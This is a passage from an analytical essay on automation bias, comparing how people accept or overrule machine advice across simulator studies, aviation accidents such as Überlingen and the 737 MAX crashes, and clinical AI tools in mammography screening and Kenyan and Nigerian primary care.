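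In the first experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 participants with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to check. Of the 14 participants without it, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. If the participants with the aid would have done as well alone, about 15 of them got the fault wrong because of the aid.

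Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Participants who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it spent about the same time as before. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who accepted the mistake had looked at the readings without taking them in.

To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 participants and stopped the simulation as soon as each one had responded to a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis:

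| What they had done | Participants |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Had opened them all and reported the contradiction | 1 |

Only one person knowingly went against the evidence. Skitka's explanation fits the six who didn't finish checking, but the other four looked and didn't notice the contradiction. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the reading had been much lower. They may have misread it, or read it correctly and then remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. Because they were asked after the decision, their answers can't show which happened.

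In the experiment from *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers who looked up the line that exposed an error always corrected it. Manzey and colleagues' participants opened the right readings and still accepted the error, so a log of what they opened would have wrongly suggested that they had checked properly. This is a problem for any hospital that uses logs of opened images or test results to show that clinicians review AI output. Asking reviewers to write down a reading before they accept the advice might be a better test of attention, though neither experiment tried it.

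### Learning from one failure

In the second experiment, half of the participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Participants who had seen the early failure also opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on later faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid partly recovered as it got more diagnoses right, but they continued to check.

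Participants who had never seen the aid fail did not accept a wrong diagnosis more often after a longer run of correct ones. Six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to show that experience made people more careful, but they don't support the idea that people grow careless within a few hours. Months of use might have a different effect.

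Skitka's students each experienced 12 failures of the automated aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. One reason may be that they often didn't find out the aid had failed. If they missed a gauge in the red zone, it returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas in the life-support simulation a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Showing trainees a deliberate failure may therefore work only if they learn that the aid failed.

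### Commercial pilots in icing conditions

Most of these participants were students, and professional pilots might be harder to mislead. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Describing this line of research, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, despite a reminder about five other indicators of a fire. The error is partly understandable, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while a real engine fire could destroy it.

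Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 commercial pilots decide how to respond to icing. Ice on the wings or tailplane can cause a stall, in which the surface stops producing enough lift. The recoveries are nearly opposite, so mistaking either stall for the other is dangerous. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but pulls back on the controls to recover from a tailplane stall.

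Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the other nine had a command display that recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time. The pilots could also feel the airframe or the controls shake, as they would in a real aircraft.

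Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the pilots stalled:

| Information available | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
| Accurate information | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate information | 88.89% |

Inaccurate information nearly tripled the stall rate compared with having no aid. If the percentages apply to all the approaches, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time stalled on about 39% of them, so they would have done better without it. This estimate is rough because Bragg and colleagues don't give the number of approaches behind each percentage or say whether the mix of icing conditions was the same.

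Inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command. Bragg and colleagues suggest using commands when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have very serious consequences. An aid that helps a crew decide where to divert a flight can likewise either describe the situation or recommend an action. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, however, participants accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a response, or carried out the response after they agreed. All three versions displayed the same wrong diagnosis, so leaving the response to the participant did not remove the original error.

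### How often the aid can be wrong

Three of these experiments compared people with and without an aid, both when it was right and when it failed. That is enough to estimate how often an aid can fail before it does more harm than good:

| Task | Gain when the aid was right, in points | Loss when it failed, in points | Failure rate at which they cancel | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
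| Responding to gauges and map points (Skitka) | 12.7 | 51.5 | 20% | 12% |
| Diagnosing life-support faults (Manzey and colleagues, first experiment) | about 9 | 36 | 20% | 5% |
| Avoiding a stall in icing (Sarter and Schroeder) | 11.9 | 58.9 | 17% | 30% |

The break-even rates are similar across different tasks, but three experiments are too few to establish a general rule. The lay people who judged photographs of skin could tolerate a much higher failure rate, nearly 40%. In the simulators, people without an aid already handled most events well, so there was little for good advice to improve.

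The calculation weights every mistake equally and assumes that people respond the same way to each failure. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests that responses vary, at least when people notice a failure, so an aid that fails often and obviously might do less harm than these rates imply.

### A language model and an accident-aware assistant

The older aids gave short, fixed messages. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study*, tested a language model that pilots could question by voice or text. They recruited 23 pilots, most of them private pilots, to fly a simulated Beech G36, a small propeller plane, from a mountain airport in Colorado. Some pilots could consult Claude 3 Opus, which could search aviation documents, including the aircraft's manual. The others had LISA, a system the research team built, which compares the state of the aircraft with past accidents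 and issues short warnings unprompted.

In the first scenario, the engine produced too little power, and the only safe decision was to abandon the take-off. All the pilots with Claude took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the air was hot and thin, the wind favoured the more dangerous runway, and the pilots had to keep the wing flaps up. Every pilot with LISA climbed to safety, but only four of the 11 with Claude did.

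Two of those 11 pilots consulted Claude in the second scenario, and both crashed. Claude had recommended extending the flaps slightly, which helps many training aircraft take off but was wrong for this one under these conditions. Arnold and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to this advice and call them the first such result.

The evidence doesn't show that the two crashes were harmful switches. According to Arnold and colleagues, the advice confirmed a mistaken belief that most pilots already had, and it settled the doubts of a pilot who might otherwise have reconsidered. If so, that pilot lost a chance to make a beneficial switch. How much the advice contributed is also unclear. If both pilots who asked Claude failed the scenario, so did five of the nine who didn't ask. At that rate, two pilots without any advice would both fail about three times in ten.

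LISA's success is more striking, but the comparison doesn't isolate its cause. LISA gave brief, unprompted advice and drew on accident records, while Claude answered only when asked and gave long answers. The researchers also designed both LISA and the scenarios, and no group flew without an assistant. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024 and is several generations old, so its error is weak evidence of how often a current model would give wrong advice. A newer model that still answered only when asked would not have helped the nine pilots who never asked anything.

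Arnold and colleagues report no wrong warnings from LISA, so the experiment can't show how pilots would respond to one. One inexperienced pilot deliberately ignored its advice and later blamed it for not preventing the accidents. The pilots had unlimited time to plan before each flight, so a future version of the experiment could count switches with little extra work by recording the runway and flap setting each pilot chose and comparing them with the actual take-off. It could also include some wrong warnings among the right ones.

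## Accident investigations in which a correct warning or action was overruled

Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster, whereas researchers using a simulator decide in advance when the advice will be wrong. Investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, how one person or system came to overrule another, but they can't tell how often this happens, because when a crew settles a disagreement correctly, the flight lands safely and nobody investigates it.

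### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks the transponder signals of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how long each will take to reach its closest point. At cruising altitude, it gives a warning ("traffic, traffic") when about 48 seconds remain and a command when about 35 remain. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots have to carry out the command themselves, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will start within five seconds.

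On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were heading for the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS issued its commands. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives this sequence:

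| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend. TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | |
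| 30 | Pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes the controls forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb". Copilot: "It says climb!" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

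The Tupolev's copilot was right both times he spoke, but he had no official duties on this flight and sat behind the pilots. The instructor, who was in command, had already decided. The pilot's pull on the controls 30 seconds before the collision could have been the start of a climb, although the BFU thinks he was only moderating a steep descent. The controller then ended the discussion with a second order.

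The crew missed a beneficial switch. They had already decided to descend when TCAS contradicted that decision, and they kept descending. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't already told them to descend.

The controller gave his order too late to keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules required, but the order was not dangerous in itself. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The collision happened because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS.

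The controller could not correct this, because TCAS did not transmit its commands to the ground. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent did not become clear on his screen until eight seconds before the collision. He also missed the Boeing crew's radio message while he was working alone at two workstations and another aircraft was calling him on a different frequency. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him, but the connection was down.

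### The same conflict over Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in much the same way. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller saw that a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 were converging. According to the Aviation Safety Network, he told the 747 to descend when he should have told the DC-10. TCAS then issued a climb command to the 747 and a descend command to the DC-10. The DC-10's crew followed the TCAS command, but the 747's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

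Fullbrook reports that the two aircraft missed each other by about 10 metres because the DC-10's pilot saw what was happening and pulled up while the 747's crew dived more steeply. The 747 was carrying 427 people, and the manoeuvre caused 100 injuries, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

The two 747 pilots and the Tupolev's instructor made the same choice. The difference was whether anyone could see the other aircraft well enough to escape at the last moment. At Überlingen it was dark, and the aircraft were closing at about 700 knots. The Tupolev's commander had seen the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but it is hard to judge height or distance from a light in a night sky. Counting only collisions would leave out the Japanese case, although the mistake was just as serious.

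### Giving TCAS the last word

The instructor's decision was understandable, because the rules before Überlingen were ambiguous and the Tupolev's pilots had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command but also left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres in one place and described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision in another.

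In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Japanese investigators made a similar request. Under ICAO's present rule, as the pilots' information service OPSGROUP explains it, a crew must follow a TCAS command unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall.

There are good reasons to give TCAS precedence here. The crew have about half a minute, too little time to consult anyone. TCAS has newer information than the controller and measures altitude far better than a pilot can judge it by eye. In the BFU's view, the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Clinicians' usual advantage over an AI system is having information it lacks, and pilots mostly don't have that advantage over TCAS.

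Coordination matters even more, because each crew's TCAS command is safe only if the other crew does not do the opposite of its own. A rule that put the controller first would not have helped at Überlingen, because he had given the Boeing's crew no order to follow in place of TCAS. Under a rule that puts TCAS first, both crews follow compatible instructions without having to talk to each other.

Few medical decisions have these features. A radiologist who rejects an AI system's mark doesn't make another radiologist's correct decision dangerous, and there is usually time to look again or order another test. Most rules on medical AI therefore leave the final decision to a person. Requiring people to obey an unreliable system would also be a poor rule, as shown by the simulator pilots who stalled after receiving inaccurate icing information. The TCAS rule supports giving a machine precedence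 in a narrow task where it has better information and delay is dangerous, but it only weakly supports doing so in medicine generally.

### What pilots do when the command comes

Pilots' compliance with TCAS commands is one of the few things researchers can study in ordinary flights as well as accidents, because radar records how each aircraft responded. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has used these records to check whether pilots comply. Fortune (2015) reported on an early study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action after a first alarm and 36% after a follow-up alarm.

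*What's Going On Up There*, a later study by Drozdowski and Michalski covering nine million flight hours over Europe, found much lower compliance. Pilots correctly followed only 38% of commands, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal puts opposite responses at 33%, measured eight seconds after the command. After 12 seconds more pilots were complying, but pilots still flew almost a third of the commands incorrectly.

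The two studies may have used different criteria, so compliance has not necessarily got worse. A failure to comply also does not always mean that the pilot overruled the machine. About half of the pilots told to climb or descend did not do so fast enough, but a pilot who climbs too gently has accepted the advice and carried it out badly. Opposite responses to these two commands were less common, at up to 22%.

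Even a pilot who does the opposite of what an alert commands may have misunderstood it. In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an Airbus pilot who was climbing when TCAS issued the command "adjust vertical speed". The pilot should have climbed more slowly but climbed much faster. Clearer wording would help a pilot like this more than being told to trust the system.

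Some pilots ignore commands on purpose. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, which put the share of commands not followed at 15%. The most common reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Relying on sight may be sound in daylight with slow traffic, but the Tupolev's crew could also see the other aircraft. The gap between 15% in the survey and 58% in the radar data suggests that many pilots don't realise they haven't complied, though the two figures also measure slightly different things.

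So crews still do not comply reliably, despite a clear rule of precedence, years of publicity and a famous accident. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study was "not well placed" to determine whether these failures made flying less safe. Manufacturers have meanwhile changed the equipment. Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of commands in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow the commands they receive.

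### A machine that acted against its pilots

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were right to try to keep the nose up, but an automatic system called MCAS kept pushing it down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time, and that sensor was faulty on both flights. The pilots used switches on the control column to raise the nose, but MCAS repeatedly lowered it again.

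The MCAS case resembles a harmful switch only in that a correct human action gave way to a wrong automatic one. MCAS gave the pilots no advice to consider, and Boeing had not described the system in the manuals that the Lion Air pilots used. A closer medical parallel would be an infusion pump that kept changing a dose back after a nurse had corrected it. Making people more sceptical of AI recommendations would not prevent this kind of failure. The remedies are instead a second sensor, a limit on how often the system can act, and an off switch that the operator knows about.

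The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that was lowering the nose and landed safely. But they left this out of their entry in the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how they had regained control. Successful overrides are often poorly recorded, even when the information could save another crew.

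### First officers who did not speak up

An airliner's captain makes the final decisions, and the first officer is supposed to monitor the captain and object to mistakes. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70.

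The unchallenged errors were serious. The NTSB had already identified 53 of them as causes of the accidents and another 12 as contributing factors. Its counts also show which kinds of error most often went unchallenged:

| Type of error | Errors | Known to have gone unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the flight's situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 | 55% |
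| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All types, including four others | 232 | 70 | 30% |

Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors. A typical error was continuing an unstable approach instead of climbing away and trying again. A first officer who notices a skipped checklist can point to the checklist, but objecting to a decision means setting one's judgment against the captain's. That might explain the difference, but the NTSB could not tell whether the first officers had noticed an error and kept quiet or had not noticed it. Training people to speak up would help only if they had noticed the error.

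The last column is also not a failure rate for first officers in general. Colleagues did not necessarily challenge the other 70% of errors, because investigators sometimes lacked the evidence to tell. The study also included only accidents. The NTSB started with 293, kept the 75 it had investigated in depth, and then selected the 37 in which it had already cited the crew's performance. The problem looks much smaller in a broader sample. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found poor crew coordination in about 15.

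Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so the captain flies about half the time, but the NTSB found that the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Captains may take over when conditions are difficult, which would explain some of this. But when the NTSB looked only at the 15 accidents least likely to be affected by such choices, the captain was still flying in 13. The NTSB drew no conclusion from so few cases, but a first officer may find it harder to correct a captain who is both in command and at the controls.

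### A doubt during take-off

The study treats an error as caught once a colleague challenges it, even if the captain rejects the challenge, as happened in one of the 37 accidents. On 13 January 1982, Air Florida flight 90 began its take-off from Washington in heavy snow. The crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off, and ice had blocked the sensors for the main power gauges, so the gauges showed normal take-off power while the engines were producing much less.

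The first officer, who was flying, said that something was "not right" as the aircraft gathered speed. "Yes it is, there's eighty," the captain replied, referring to their airspeed in knots. The first officer disagreed, then said "maybe it is", and a few seconds later "I don't know". The captain continued the take-off. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died.

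The first officer had noticed a real problem, but after hearing a confident second opinion, he said, "Maybe it is." He may have changed his mind, which would be a harmful switch, or he may have still believed that something was wrong and left the decision to the captain. The recording of his words can't show which. In either case, his doubt had no effect while there was still time to stop.

The two pilots could have stopped the take-off without agreeing on who was right. Stopping at low speed usually causes little more than a delay, so a crew could agree beforehand that a serious doubt from either pilot is enough reason to stop. The rule would need a maximum speed, because stopping becomes dangerous once the aircraft is too fast for the remaining runway. One of the NTSB's examples of a bad tactical decision is a take-off that the crew abandoned too late.

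## Records from clinics and screening programmes that use AI

Accident investigators mostly see disagreements that ended badly. Clinics and screening programmes that use AI also record ordinary disagreements, so their records could in principle be used to calculate *h* and *b* for everyday care. This would require a first judgment saved before the review, a record of who changed it, and later evidence of which judgment was right. None of the studies below has all three for every case.

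### Women whom only the AI flagged

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing any AI output. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a programme director at a consensus meeting. They also discussed every mammogram that Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave its highest risk score. The radiologists could see the AI's results at the meeting.

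Adding the AI raised the number of cases at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. The published totals also show, by subtraction, how the meeting treated each kind of flag:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases | Recalled | Dismissed | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 627 | 13 |
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 712 | 10 |
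| Both | 362 | 275 (76%) | 87 | 92 |

One of the 13 cancers in the first row belonged to a woman whom the AI had flagged for the wrong breast.

In the AI-only cases, the first judgment was the two radiologists' decision not to recall. The AI and the meeting overturned it for 149 women, of whom 10 had cancer and 139 did not. The radiologists had cleared about 13,940 women without a known cancer, so *h* was about 1.0% (139 women). There were about 14 needless recalls for each extra cancer, which is at the favourable end of the range implied by the Dutch radiologists' thresholds. But all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a slow-growing type, and some might never have caused harm.

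*b* depends on how many cancers the radiologists missed, which nobody yet knows. If they missed about 30%, as earlier German figures suggest, the AI and the meeting found about 10 of 45 missed cancers, or 22%.

The 712 dismissals are harder to judge. Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as cancer-free if the meeting recommended no further tests, so a dismissal could not be counted as wrong. They acknowledge that their follow-up was too short to find interval cancers or cancers at the next screen, due after two years.

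The Norwegian screening records give a baseline for human second opinions: Martiniussen and colleagues found that at least 1.3% of the women whom consensus meetings had dismissed later had cancer. At that rate, about nine of the 712 German women would have it. In Warren and colleagues' study, the rate was about 3.4% among women whose AI recalls were overruled by arbiters, excluding cancers found at the original screening. At that rate, the German figure would be about 24. The German meeting may therefore have dismissed at least as many women with cancer as the ten it found through the AI. Some of those cancers would have been invisible at the time or started growing later.

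The meeting recalled 15 women for each cancer it found among the cases that only the AI had flagged, and 32 for each cancer among those that only a radiologist had flagged. It may have held the AI's flags to a stricter standard, in which case it would have missed some cancers. Or many of the AI's false alarms may have been easy to recognise. For example, no cancers were found among the cases that the AI had flagged only for calcifications with lower scores.

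A Hungarian programme dismissed far more of the AI's flags (97%). In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), a single radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI flagged. Across two pilots and a period of live use, the AI flagged 2,606 such cases, which led to 70 extra recalls and 24 extra cancers detected. That is only about two needless recalls per extra cancer, but judging whether the dismissals were correct would also take long follow-up.

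### An AI reader whose output nobody saw

The live part of Kelly and colleagues' study covered 9,266 mammograms from 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. Google's system analysed each one, but the readers never saw its output, so it could not cause a switch in either direction. People still did all the usual reading. The finding that AI cut reading time by almost a third comes from a simulation on older mammograms, although Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) attributes it to the live part.

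A silent trial gives two independent opinions on each case, and it can expose problems before they affect patients. Kelly and colleagues had set the AI's recall threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks they found that it would recall far too many women, so they made it stricter:

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
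| Service 1, stricter threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, stricter threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 met this target after the change, but at service 2 the gap was still more than five points. The researchers suggest that newer mammography machines, a different mix of patients and more selective human readers had all widened the gap since 2016.

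If the system had been live, arbiters would have faced many more false alarms in the first weeks than later. A switch rate averaged over the whole period would have been wrong for both thresholds. The researchers had to choose the new threshold by recall rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. The 73 cancers in the live part, all found during the same round of screening, are too few to show how many cancers the stricter threshold would miss.

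### More cancers found in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial followed about 106,000 women for two years, so it could count interval cancers. Half of the women had ordinary double reading. For the rest, a risk score from the AI system Transpara determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the radiologists could see what the system had marked. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

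The trial gives a net result and doesn't isolate individual switches, because the AI changed both how many people read a mammogram and what they saw, and the two groups contained different women.

Topol, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I.*, reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 12% fewer interval cancers, with the same false-positive rate of 1.4%. The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply the following:

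| For every 100 cancers in the ordinary group | Ordinary reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Interval cancers | 26 | 23 |

Screening with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared between screens. A later screen would probably have found most of the other 18, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer two years earlier can matter a great deal, but the longer-term benefit is still uncertain.

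Topol argues that the evidence justifies using AI for every mammogram. The net result is the most useful evidence for a programme choosing between MASAI's two arrangements. It is less useful for improving the AI arrangement, because it can't show how many cancers the system marked and radiologists then dismissed.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

In primary care, the AI more often reviews the clinician. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's AI Consult tool, which sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o after each important field is completed, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert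 opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing with either the original plan or a new one.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. They saw 20,589 patients during the study, and the clinicians without it saw 18,990. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

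One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect. Harmful switches are less likely to produce such stories, because a clinician who drops a correct plan on the AI's advice may never learn that the plan was correct.

Korom and colleagues report no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. The evidence for this comes from two sources:

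- Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. In three of the seven, following the AI's advice would probably have prevented or reduced harm. But this system depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it.
- Penda's own staff had audited 100 random cases from an earlier version, comparing the notes before and after the advice. They found no harmful effect in the 99 cases they could assess. By the usual rule of thumb, that is compatible with harm in up to 3% of visits, or 12,000 a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

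The tool sometimes flagged plans that may have been right. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Physicians found a serious diagnostic error in only 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and a serious treatment error in 68% of those that ended with one about treatment. In the remaining visits, following the alert could have led to a harmful switch, although if the advice was safe, the clinician would often have replaced one acceptable plan with another.

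Penda also encouraged clinicians to resolve red alerts by telling them how often they left one unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. By the end of the study, about 20% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert, compared with about 40% in the other group, where the tool ran silently. An unresolved alert counted against clinicians even when they were right to reject it, so this feedback could push them towards harmful switches as well as beneficial ones.

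In the AI group, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That benefit would not appear in a count of switches, because the first judgments were already better.

### What happened to the patients

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested nearly the same tool on 9,691 Penda patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

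Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged 918 to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Bad advice could therefore have caused a harmful switch in at most about 4% of these cases, even if clinicians had always followed it. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases.

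For red alerts, then, not acting on good advice seems to have been a much bigger problem than following bad advice. But the review doesn't give *h* or *b*, because the panel assessed the advice and the clinician's response to it, not whether the original plan was right.

### Plans written before and after advice

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics that recorded care plans before and after AI review. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently, and neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care.

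The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of visits that the AI had helped them give better care. Physicians who later compared the original and revised plans, without being told which was which, saw little improvement. They expected equal harm from both plans in about half of the cases, and in the rest they preferred the original almost as often as the revision. Reading order affected their preference more than the AI's advice did.

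Laboratory tests gave a more objective check on three conditions:

| Condition | Change after the AI's feedback | Tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 tests dropped | 1 |
| Anaemia | 27 tests added | 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 tests added | 1 |

In hindsight, 32 of these changes were right and 41 were wrong. Hindsight is a harsh standard, because a doctor can have good reason to order a test that turns out negative, and the urine test cost only about 50 cents. Still, the added tests found very few of the missed cases.

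In the one case where a malaria test was wrongly dropped, the AI had advised the health worker to confirm that the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan. The AI's advice did not cause this error, so a review can produce a harmful switch even when the advice is sound.

Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model to compare each recommendation with the physician's own plan. Health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. If the physician's plan is a fair standard, the health workers could barely tell better recommendations from worse ones.

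The measured improvement also depends on who rates the plans. Academic doctors reviewed the notes of 59 patients, selected mostly because the original plan looked harmful or the revision had made a large difference. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined these patients saw a drop of only about four points, which was not statistically significant. The academics may have had better judgment, especially about the long-term risks of high blood pressure, or the physicians may have known things missing from the notes. The raters in the first Penda study also saw only notes, and the tool had made those notes longer, so part of the fall in errors there may be due to better documentation.

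### Physicians who disagreed with an urgent-care AI

Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discusses a study of K Health's AI system, which questioned patients in a chat, searched their medical records and recommended a diagnosis and treatment before they saw a physician online. Experts rated the AI's recommendations as optimal or reasonable in 86% of 461 visits and the physicians' final decisions in 79%.

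The physician's decision was worse in 71 visits and the AI's was worse in 40. If the physicians had read the AI's advice and rejected it each time, they would have made up to 71 harmful switches and up to 40 beneficial ones. That corresponds to an *h* of about 18% and a *b* of about 62%.

But a difference between two recommendations doesn't show that one party overruled the other. If a physician never read the AI's advice, the figures would only compare two separate opinions. Counting switches would require a record of which physicians opened the advice before they decided.

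The ratings are also open to question. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two experts disagreed so much that a third was needed. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation.

### What the records would have to hold

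A hospital that wanted both switch rates would need to record the following:

| Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The first judgment, saved before any advice appears | Nobody can tell whether the clinician ever held the right answer. |
| The advice, the AI's version and threshold, and whether the clinician opened it | An independent disagreement can look like an overruling. |
| The final judgment and who made it | Changes of mind and overrulings become mixed together. |
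| An outcome that does not depend on the reviewer's decision | Every dismissed warning can count as a correct dismissal. |
| The same changes among clinicians who see no advice | Ordinary second thoughts look like effects of the AI. |

Penda already has much of this data. Its system stores the notes at each AI check, the AI's response and the final notes. The system also runs silently for clinicians without the tool, so researchers could measure how often those clinicians revise a plan unprompted. Penda mostly lacks an independent check of whether the plan was right before and after each change.

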